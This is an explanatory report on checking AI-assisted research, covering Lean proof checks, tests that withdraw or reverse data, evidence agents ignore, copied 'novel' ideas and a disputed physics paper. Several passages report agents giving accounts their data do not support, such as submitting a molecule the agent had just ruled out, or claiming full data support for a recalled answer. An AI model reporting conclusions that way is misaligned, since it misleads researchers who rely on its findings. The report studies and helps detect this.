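Proof checkers are designed to catch such errors. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then uses fixed rules to check that every step follows from the axioms and theorems it has already checked. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, so the reader doesn't need to trust the author or follow the argument.

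About 45% of the OpenAI manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), from the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians. A mathematician still needs to read the proofs in the other 400 or so.

Lean can't tell whether the formal theorem means the same as the sentence in the paper. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might formalise it like this:

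> For every even number *n* greater than 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, if *p* and *q* are both prime, then *p* + *q* = *n*.

This statement resembles Goldbach's conjecture but is trivially true. Let *p* and *q* both be 4. They aren't prime, so the condition after "if" is false, which makes the whole statement true for any *n*. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it, but that proof would bring Goldbach's conjecture no closer to a solution. The correct version requires that *p* and *q* are prime *and* add up to *n*.

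Ordinary symbols can also have unexpected meanings in Lean. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Division by zero also gives 0 in Lean's standard number systems, although mathematicians usually leave it undefined. A theorem that relies on either convention may differ from the one in the paper.

A reader can check the match without following the proof:

1. Compile the code on another computer, with the version of Lean that the authors used.
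2. Look for "sorry", the word that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof, and have Lean list the axioms that the theorem depends on. An added axiom could assume the very thing that needs proof.
3. Read the final theorem and every definition it uses, write down in plain words what it states, and only then compare this with the paper.
4. Try the definitions on easy cases. A definition of "prime" should accept 7 and reject 9.
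5. Note which of the paper's results the code covers, since it may prove a lemma and leave the main theorem in prose.

The third step requires someone who knows the subject, but it usually takes far less time than checking the proof. A theorem that fits on one page can have a proof several hundred pages long.

If a manuscript has no code, a reader can still test its formulas on small cases. Comparing a formula's result for 1 or 2 with one worked out by hand will often reveal a wrong sign. A mismatch is enough to reject the formula, but even if the results match, it may still be wrong for other values.

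Checked proofs also have a limit in the empirical sciences. Suppose a model proves in Lean that hailstones grow larger when freezing starts earlier. The proof would hold for the growth equations in the formal statement, but only measurements of real storms could show whether those equations describe how hail grows.

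## How to test whether a conclusion depends on the data

An agent can run the right code on the right file and still base its conclusion on something else, such as a textbook in its training data or the hypothesis in the prompt. To test for this, a researcher can change the data and ask the same question again. If the agent reaches the same conclusion when the data support the opposite one, its answer is not evidence of what the data show.

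### Ways to change the evidence

| Version | What the researcher changes | What it means if the conclusion stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral edit | Reorders the rows or renames the files | This is the expected result. If the answer changes, the agent is inconsistent and the other versions are hard to read |
| No data | Sends only the question | The agent can reach the conclusion without the data, though it may still use them when it has them |
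| Evidence withdrawn | Deletes the column or group that decides the question | The agent relied on memory, or ruled out the other answers |
| Labels shuffled | Reassigns the outcomes at random | The agent doesn't need the real link between cause and outcome |
| Effect reversed | Edits the data so that they support a different answer | The agent ignored the data or overruled them |
| Names hidden | Replaces recognisable names with codes, in the data and the question | The agent can reach the conclusion without recognising the subject |

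Each run needs a new session and the same wording, without the researcher's own opinion. The researcher also has to recompute the deciding number on every edited file, because a random shuffle can leave part of the original effect in place by luck. (Unlike the shuffled data in a null model, these go to the agent.)

### An invented example

Suppose the hail researcher asks an agent whether the largest hailstones in the spreadsheet are larger, smaller or no different on dusty days, or whether there isn't enough data to decide. To reverse the effect, the researcher gives the dustiest day the lowest dust reading, the second dustiest the second lowest, and so on. If half the days count as dusty, the averages swap, to 24 mm on dusty days and 31 mm on clear ones. The researcher asks the question ten times with each version of the spreadsheet.

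| Version | "Larger" | "Smaller" | "No different" or "can't tell" | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 0 | Larger |
| Rows reordered | 10 | 0 | 0 | Larger |
| No data | 8 | 0 | 2 | Can't tell |
| Dust readings shuffled | 6 | 0 | 4 | No different |
| Dust readings reversed | 4 | 6 | 0 | Smaller |
| Reversed, with columns named A and B | 0 | 10 | 0 | Smaller |

The first row is weaker support than it looks, because the agent gives the same answer eight times out of ten without the spreadsheet. It says "larger" in all ten runs when the data support that answer and in four of ten when they support the opposite, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Someone who hasn't seen the spreadsheet and starts at 50% should be only 71% confident that the averages point that way after hearing "larger" from this agent.

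The last row shows that the agent can do the analysis. It goes wrong when it can see that the columns are about dust and hail, so the researcher should also hide the column names in the original file and use the answer the agent gives from that version.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. A result that appears in four of ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. If the agent behaved the same way on the original and shuffled data, a gap as large as ten runs to six would still appear about 9% of the time, and one as large as ten to four would appear 1% of the time. Ten runs per version can therefore expose a serious problem but are too few to rank two similar agents.

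This test is more useful when a conclusion depends on many steps or on the agent's judgment. It is unnecessary for two averages, which take a minute to recompute. An agent that passes may still have analysed the data badly, and the data may be wrong.

### Correct answers that don't need the data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran tests like these on research agents. Most of their questions came from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions about findings from published single-cell studies. These studies measure how active each gene is in individual cells. The agent receives the question, some background and the study's data.

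Zhang and Li found 22 questions that a single statistic could decide, then dropped four because the data didn't support the official answer. For each of the remaining 18, they specified the statistic in advance and built three edited datasets:

- In the neutral version, they changed the order of the cells and genes and renamed the donors.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the deciding evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question or the healthy patients needed for a comparison.
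- In the reversed version, they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also passed all the files, including the originals, through the same program, because an agent in an early trial had discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

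The agents were Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra) and Biomni, a biomedical agent running Sonnet 5. None had web access. Each answered every version three times, except Biomni, which answered each version once.

One question asked for the gene that marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the hamstring tendon. The official answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When they swapped its values with those of a muscle gene, Opus 5.5 still chose PECAM1. All 16 runs on this question were correct with the original data, but only three also responded to both edits.

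*Evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA) is the share of runs that meet all three conditions. Let $a(E)$ be the agent's answer from the original data $E$, and $c^*$ the official answer. Let $E_w$ be the data with the evidence withdrawn, $E_r$ the reversed data and $c'$ the option that the reversed data support. Then

$$\text{EGA}=\Pr\left[a(E)=c^*\ \wedge\ \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E)\ \vee\ \text{flag}(E_w)\big)\ \wedge\ a(E_r)=c'\right]$$

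where $\text{flag}(E_w)$ means that the agent explicitly states that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. In words, the agent has to be right on the original data, change its answer or flag the problem when the evidence is gone, and switch to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
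| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models in Claude Code averaged 95% accuracy but only 41% EGA, mostly because they could answer 83% of the questions without any data. They still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit after Zhang and Li removed the evidence. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the models gave the answer it supported in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%.

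Fewer than half of the correct runs met both extra conditions. In about a fifth, the agent followed the reversed data but kept its answer when the evidence was missing, which suggests it reached the answer by elimination. In a similar share, it kept the official answer in both conditions, which suggests it recalled the answer.

EGA is arguably too strict about elimination, since an agent that measures the other three genes, finds that none fits and picks the fourth has used the data. If readers accept that reasoning, the 61% that followed reversed data is a better guide than 41%. EGA is also lenient about withdrawals, because an agent gets credit for changing its answer even if the new answer is just a different guess. This accounts for part of Haiku's lead. When Zhang and Li required an explicit flag, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

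The multiple-choice format also made the agents look worse. Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" cut the credit on withdrawn data from 77% to 31%, and no agent chose it when the data were intact. A researcher can easily add the same option to any question. The option helped much less with reversed data, which had an answer the agents didn't expect.

With only 18 questions, the differences between agents are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for how often Sonnet 5 follows reversed data runs from 30% to 74%. Agents may also have read the published studies behind the questions. This is less of a problem with a researcher's unpublished data.

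### What hiding the gene names did

The agents might have ignored reversed data because they couldn't analyse them. To check, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced each name with a code, using the same code in the data, question, options and background. The evidence was unchanged, but the agents could no longer recognise the genes.

| Claude models, ten questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
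|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

Hiding names lowered accuracy without data almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but barely changed accuracy with data. The agents could do the analysis, and they nearly always followed it once they had no familiar answer to rely on. Hiding names can also remove other clues, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

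Replacing names with codes doesn't always hide the subject. The models still answered one question correctly 80% of the time without data, because the background was enough to identify the study. A researcher should repeat the no-data version after replacing the names, to check that the answer is hidden.

Zhang and Li also used four problems with synthetic genetic data, where agents had little to remember. When the edits changed the true answer in a known way, the agents' answers changed to match in 53% of cases. Repeated runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so the agents' main limitation was imprecise analysis.

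### Shuffled results in gene experiments

Some agents choose experiments in rounds, using earlier results to decide what to try next. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) simulated this with published data in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. In each of five rounds, the agent picked 128 genes to switch off and learned which ones had the desired effect. In another set of runs, they shuffled those results before the agent saw them.

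Averaged over five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 53 effective genes with real results and 54 with shuffled ones. Shuffling the results made no difference, so its choices must have come mostly from prior knowledge about the genes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, did use the results it was given. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) had agents look for genes that change the appearance of cells. Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 genes with real results, 18.4 with shuffled results and 20.4 with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little from real results (21.8, compared with 20.1 without them), perhaps partly because 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the collection.

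A model's performance can still come mostly from prior knowledge, even when it has data. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many effective genes as random selection when it was given the results of earlier rounds, and 4.38 times as many when it wasn't. But in the study by Wainrib and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 did less than twice as well as random selection when it wasn't given results. These models seem to rely on results more when they have less prior knowledge of the subject, which fits the effect of hiding gene names.

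### Evidence that agents collect but don't use

Another approach is to read what agents write as they work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material, building a model of a surface, training a model to predict a material's properties or operating an atomic force microscope. Planning a chemical synthesis required more strategy. In the other three domains, the agent had to infer the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit.

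The experiments used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind today's best models. Each model ran in two kinds of agent software, and the choice of software made little difference to performance.

The findings about reasoning come from a sample of 626 traces (records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results). Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labelled steps in the traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, then linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the judgment it informed. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels and links, though approving a label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

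| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent collected evidence and never used it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a structure for an unknown molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three, and the agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

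The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent left each result unused 5% of the time, independently, a trace with 22 results would have a 68% chance of containing at least one. Some of the unused results may have been trivial, and the rate was highest (82%) in the procedural tasks. Agents that did more had more chances to leave something unused, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 81% and GPT-OSS-120B only 35%.

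The 26% has a similar problem, because it includes traces where nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Depending on the model, 8% to 24% of traces contained a contradiction that the agent never resolved. That is a more direct measure of failure, and still a worrying one. (For the two commercial models, the paper's appendix gives different rates in its text and its table. The table fits the headline figures better.)

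Ríos-García and colleagues also restarted agents from partway through earlier runs. Agents restarted near the end of a failed attempt to identify a molecule or an ion succeeded at most 12% of the time. An agent that has already gone wrong is therefore a poor choice for checking its own conclusion.

### Right results with wrong explanations

Even when an answer follows the data, the explanation may not. In Eulig's particle-physics study, AI agents had to distinguish muons from electrons by when the particles' light reached a detector in ice. In 7 of 28 runs, the agents used wrong reasoning to reach a result that looked right. Twenty runs used Claude Opus 4.6, and eight used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro.

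A good method is to measure the fraction of the light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first flash. This fraction is higher for muons because one short stretch of their track sends light straight to the detector. All five Claude runs that were given this formula used it correctly, but none of the five that had to find their own method discovered it.

Three of those five instead measured the light in the first 20% to 25% of each event's *total duration*. At 10 metres, electrons scored 0.92 and muons 0.69. The agents wrongly attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper initial flash. Electron events contained about eight times as much light, so a few late arrivals stretched their duration and pushed most of the light into the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced little light, both scored 0.51.

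Eulig recommends a check that needs only the agent's own claim. Write down the explanation, work out what it predicts under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it, and look at the data there. This exposed four of the seven cases. The three above required someone who already knew the correct measurement. Eulig designed both checks after coding the runs, so they may catch fewer errors elsewhere, and an explanation that passes can still be wrong. (The conference abstract counts eight cases instead of seven. The full paper classes one Gemini run separately because its result was wrong too.)

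If dust enlarges hail by starting ice formation early, for example, dusty days should also have larger hail in another region or season.

### When keeping the old belief is reasonable

The main objection to these tests is that a good scientist doesn't abandon a well-established fact because of one odd dataset. Suppose a biologist is 99.9% sure that a gene is active in one type of cell, and one dataset in a hundred has its labels mixed up. A dataset showing the opposite should lower the biologist's confidence only to about 91%, because a labelling error is still the most likely explanation.

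One of Zhang and Li's agents, Sonnet 5, reasoned this way. Zhang and Li had altered the data so that RHO, a gene known from the eye's rod cells, appeared active in the cone cells instead. Sonnet 5 reported the conflict, suggested that the column was mislabelled and answered "rods" based on known biology. EGA counts this as a failure, but many biologists would have done the same.

Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed unremarkable reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%, compared with 61% overall). This is a good reply to the objection for the runs that didn't mention a conflict. Hiding the names doesn't help answer it, because a careful scientist would also trust the data more without the reason to doubt them.

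Withdrawing the data is a better test, since missing evidence doesn't contradict the conclusion. An agent can still believe that PECAM1 is the right marker, but it should say that the data no longer show this. Claude said the data were insufficient to settle the question in only 35% of runs. It claimed full support from the data in only 16%, so in most of the rest it at least lowered its assessment.

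The objection is weaker against the other studies. Shuffled results carry no information, so an agent that finds as many genes with them as with real results has gained nothing from the real ones. In the tasks set by Ríos-García and colleagues, the agent could not have worked out from established facts which ions were in a particular solution. Eulig's agents contradicted their own data without giving a reason to distrust the data, although Eulig alone coded the runs.

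A researcher can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking an agent separately what the data show and what is most likely true given everything else known. The agent can then report a surprising result without having to believe it.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to whether its conclusion depends on the data, though reading it is much easier than rerunning the agent on edited data. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt to choose an answer and often didn't mention it. Models can also keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Their reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to solve the problem, so it is probably a better guide for a long calculation than for a familiar fact.

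A model's reasoning can also leave out an important part of the decision when no hint was planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes such cases and notes that a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Asking about each side separately can catch this too.

The problem affects the studies differently. EGA compares answers, so it doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues could have counted evidence as unused when the agent used it without saying so. Eulig judged the explanations in the agents' final reports without verifying that they matched the agents' reasoning, but the physics in those explanations was wrong either way.

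Asking an agent how well the data supports its answer can still be informative. Zhang and Li asked every agent this question. On reversed data, the Claude agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs where they followed the data and in 13% of the runs where they kept the official answer, a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. An admission such as "chosen by elimination" is worth believing, but the absence of one doesn't show that the agent used the data.

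## How to judge novelty and interpretation

After checking the sources, numbers and proofs, the researcher is left with claims that no lookup can settle, such as "this idea is new", "dust explains the difference" and "these two fields share a structure". These claims are often the reason for writing the paper, and interpretive claims were the least reliable kind in the Kosmos reports.

### Search for the earlier paper

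A single earlier paper can refute the claim that an idea is new. Looking for one is more useful than asking a model whether the idea is new, because a "yes" gives the researcher no source to read. When one commenter tried the fresh-session test on an essay about ageing as a defence against cancer, the models gave opinions on its novelty. Another commenter searched Google for earlier writing on the idea and found an article from 2024.

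An idea can seem new because it describes earlier work in different words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume that the ideas were copied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had newly generated 36 of the documents, and the other 14 were examples published by the developers of two AI research systems. When an expert found a likely source, Gupta and Pruthi emailed its authors, who confirmed the overlap in 12 cases (24%). In seven of these, the method matched existing work step for step, and in five, much of it came from two or three earlier papers. Including cases where the source's authors couldn't be reached, the total was 18 (36%).

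One of the copied proposals was called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Every part of its method matched part of a 2023 paper on measuring how confident a language model is. The proposal's "resonance graph" was the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is linked. Someone who searched for "resonance graph" would probably have missed the paper.

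Experts who expect copying may see too much of it, and source authors substantially lowered four of the scores. The experts also didn't examine human proposals under the same instructions, so the study doesn't show that models copy more than people do. It does show that a renamed idea can pass for a new one, since all seven step-for-step copies had passed an automatic originality check.

A better search starts by removing the new names:

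1. Describe the idea in plain words, as a series of steps and an expected result.
2. List what other fields might call each step. A model is useful here.
3. Search for each version, then look through the references of the closest paper and the later papers that cite it.
4. Compare the closest paper with the idea step by step, and write down what is left over.

The last step often narrows "this is new" to a claim that is easier to defend, such as "nobody has applied this method to hail".

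### What an empty search shows

To measure how often a search misses a copied idea, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 real papers as new proposals, then tested several ways of detecting the copies. The last column is this report's own calculation. It assumes that the checker never flags an original idea, so the true ratios are probably lower.

| Checker | Copies detected | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing, at most |
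|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a paper search | 51.3% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o with a paper search | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| OpenScholar or Turnitin (36 copies) | 0% | 1.0 |
| Either model, given the source paper | 89% | 9 |

Claude's memory was almost useless for detecting copied ideas. GPT-4o may have done better because it had written the copies. Both models recognised most copies when given the original paper, so the hard part was finding it. If even the best search finds nothing, a 50% chance that an idea is new rises to at most 76%.

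These models are old, and current research agents probably find more prior work. A researcher can measure this by rewording ten ideas from known papers in the field and asking the agent to find the source of each. If it finds eight of the ten, it misses a fifth of them, so an empty search multiplies the odds that an idea is new by at most 5.

### What happened when people carried out AI ideas

Expert ratings of novelty cannot replace a literature search. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 language-processing researchers, who wrote one each, with ideas on the same topics from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In 298 blind reviews, experts rated the AI ideas as more novel and perhaps slightly less feasible.

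Many people took this as evidence that models could have original ideas. But Gupta and Pruthi later examined four AI proposals that the study published as examples, and the source papers' authors confirmed that two of the proposals, including "Semantic Resonance", were copied or largely borrowed. Reviewers who score a proposal for novelty may not look for its source.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas from the earlier study by having 43 researchers each carry out one, assigned at random. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

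| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. This suggests that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but the evidence that the human ideas were better is mixed. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the differences after execution was statistically significant.

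The ideas' scores before the work mostly correlated only weakly with their scores afterwards. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was even negative. Excitement about a model's proposal therefore gives a researcher little reason to expect a better result from it. The human ideas may not have been their authors' best, since each author had ten days and received $300, but this doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell.

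### Models that connect everything

Claims that two fields share a structure need particular care, because models propose connections so often. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, a model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then each proposed a new idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the ideas by motivation and method. Its labels on a smaller sample had already agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

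| Kind of idea | Human papers | AI ideas, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The motivation is to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| The method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

The small model Qwen3-8B proposed connections 71% of the time with its reasoning mode on, compared with 50% with it off. Summaries of the full papers didn't bring the two models tested closer to the human pattern either.

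The task probably encourages connections to some extent, since the models saw only a handful of abstracts and had to find gaps across them. Human authors could also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of reading. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and found the same preference, but didn't test agents that can search or hold a conversation.

If a model proposes a connection for about half of all reading lists, its proposal for a particular list is weak evidence that the connection is real. The researcher could instead ask which single assumption or component to replace. Replacing something was the central move in 9.1% of the human ideas but 0.9% of those from the two models examined in more detail.

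### Two questions with unpublished answers

A model could answer a research question by remembering a published paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it was built to handle.

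Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for each question. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The personas paper's best mark was 3 out of 4 for originality.

Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours and never started over with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

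The agent working on the second question tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had also objected that six failed statistics couldn't establish a general result. But the agents usually responded to serious criticism by adding caveats, so the papers became more cautious without becoming better. A claim that nothing of this kind can work is also an interpretation, and it needs as much evidence as a positive claim.

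Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures, but stronger models have since come out. The agents did handle the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and they produced a few minor findings that interested the graders.

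### How to test an interpretation

An interpretation can be tested if it predicts something that its rivals don't:

1. Name at least one rival, including the dullest one available, such as chance or a cause that everyone already accepts.
2. Find an observation that nobody has looked at yet and for which the frame and the rival predict different results.
3. Write down both predictions and the planned analysis, with the date, before looking.
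4. Delete any wording that could disappear without changing a prediction.

In an invented example, a model notices that hail often falls on consecutive days and tells the hail researcher that English storms have a "convective memory". A more ordinary explanation is that the weather pattern that brings hail usually lasts for several days. Both explanations predict more hail on the day after a hail day. If the researcher asks what else the memory predicts and the model can only say that hail comes in runs, "convective memory" is just a new name for the lasting weather pattern. Every observation is then equally probable under both descriptions, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the researcher should remove the phrase.

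Now suppose the model's explanation is that the memory is in the ground. Rain from the first storm soaks the soil, and water evaporating from it feeds the next day's storm. This explanation predicts that the largest hail will tend to fall on soaked ground. The researcher finds records of 40 storms that, on the day after hail, spent half their path over soaked ground and half over dry ground. If lasting weather patterns are the whole explanation, the largest hailstone should fall on the soaked half about 50% of the time. The researcher writes down 65% as the new frame's prediction before looking at the records.

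If the largest stone fell on the soaked half in 27 of the 40 storms, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.65}{0.50}\right)^{27}\left(\frac{0.35}{0.50}\right)^{13}\approx 12$$

which raises the researcher's confidence in the new frame over the rival from 50% to 92%. If the storms had split evenly, 20 to 20, the ratio would have been about 0.15 and confidence would have fallen to 13%. Other rivals might survive, though. Hills could make the same places both wetter and more prone to hail, so the researcher should also check where the hail falls when the same ground is dry.

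The prediction has to come before the result because a model can produce an explanation for either outcome, as it could with dust and the size of hailstones. A free public registry such as OSF makes the prediction harder to change afterwards. Si and colleagues registered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after execution. When each review counted as a separate data point, human ideas scored significantly higher on four of five measures, but the researchers still reported that they couldn't confirm the hypothesis.

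### Frames that come before their tests

Some famous ideas would have done poorly under these rules. Commenters on the essay that proposed the fresh-session test point out that Darwin's theory explained a huge range of known facts before anyone could test much of it. They also mention the "black box" concept of Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things). A black box is a system that an observer studies only through its inputs and outputs. No experiment could refute the concept, but many fields rely on it. One commenter adds that a simpler theory can be a contribution even if it makes the same predictions as the current one.

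A frame can be useful before anyone tests it, and explaining known facts can also count as evidence for it. Suppose a frame gives each of ten known facts a 90% probability, while its rival gives each only 50%. If the facts are independent, they favour the frame by about 350 to 1. But this calculation only works for facts that the frame wasn't designed to fit. A model given all ten facts can write a frame to fit them, so the researcher could give it only five and see whether its frame also accounts for the other five. Even that is a weak test if the other five were in the model's training data.

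Darwin also took a risk in *On the Origin of Species* by writing that his theory would fail if any species had a feature formed solely for the good of another species. The theory that a benevolent designer made every species allows such features, so the two theories make different predictions.

The commenter who brought up Darwin and Ashby calls them outliers and thinks any particular person is unlikely to match them. But the commenter, who felt crushed after reading the essay while working on an AI-assisted theory, also worries that strict rules discourage people with sensible ideas. The essay's author, eggsyntax, kept the rules strict because readers who have been fooled would probably assume that any exception applied to them. A researcher can avoid both problems by keeping a promising frame and labelling it as a way of organising the facts rather than as a finding.

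Some frames are also more useful than others. In *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?*, Sood, Wan and colleagues asked seven research students for three open questions from their own work. A model wrote 27 answers for each student, who picked the most interesting ones and rated the top three. Two kinds stood out. *Reinforcing* answers cleared up the students' thinking and made them feel they were on the right track. *Reorienting* answers taught them something, challenged how they saw the problem or linked it to something they hadn't considered.

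A reinforcing answer can help someone find words for a half-formed idea, as one student said it did. But frame-conditioned elaboration produces a feeling of being on the right track, so that feeling shouldn't raise anyone's confidence. A reorienting answer is more likely to contain a checkable addition. For example, one student working on statistics learned of a measure he hadn't considered, which he could then try on his own data.

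The study measured what interested the students, not what was true or what they later used. The two kinds are based on ratings of only 21 answers. Another student complained that some answers "forced connections" between all the papers, which fits the habit Chen and colleagues found.

### The dispute over Steve Hsu's paper

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), published in *Physics Letters B*, shows how hard an AI-assisted interpretation can be to check. Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, asked whether quantum mechanics could be slightly nonlinear without conflicting with relativity. In a nonlinear version, the law governing a system would depend on the system's current state.

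In relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so they divide spacetime into successive moments differently. A theory has to give all of them consistent results. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation expresses this requirement by moving the present forward a little at one place at a time. If two places are too far apart for light to connect them, it mustn't matter where the present moves forward first. In ordinary quantum theory, it doesn't matter because operators representing measurements at the two places commute, so $AB=BA$, or $[A,B]=0$.

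Hsu worked out the extra conditions that a nonlinear theory must meet. In a simple local theory, where the law at each point depends only on an average value at that point, the conditions hold as long as distant operators commute. He argued that nonlinear evolution does not guarantee that these operators will keep commuting, and concluded that such theories conflict with relativity.

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, the companion article to his journal paper, Hsu writes that the paper's main idea "originated de novo from GPT-5". He used separate copies of models to generate and check each step, and the paper passed peer review. But in the paper's acknowledgements, he says only that he used AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", and that he checked everything himself. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, calls Hsu "commendably transparent". That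 fairly describes the companion article, but someone who read only the journal paper wouldn't learn where its main idea came from.

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim concluded that the paper was wrong. Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes Oppenheim's remark that AI is now "contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers". Woit called the paper nonsense, which one commenter thought too harsh. Another replied that the description was accurate because the paper claims to show one thing but uses criteria for another.

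A more detailed objection came from Lajos Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*. He argued that once the starting state is fixed, the evolution is an ordinary unitary operator $U$, which means that $UU^\dagger=1$. If $A$ and $B$ commute at the start, then

$$[U^\dagger A U,\;U^\dagger B U]=U^\dagger[A,B]\,U=0$$

so they still commute later. Hsu had also relied on an earlier result in which nonlinear evolution instantly entangles distant systems. Diósi replied that the law in that result was nonlocal from the beginning. A local nonlinear law can allow signals faster than light, but only if the systems are already entangled and someone measures them. That is a different problem from the one Hsu claimed to have found.

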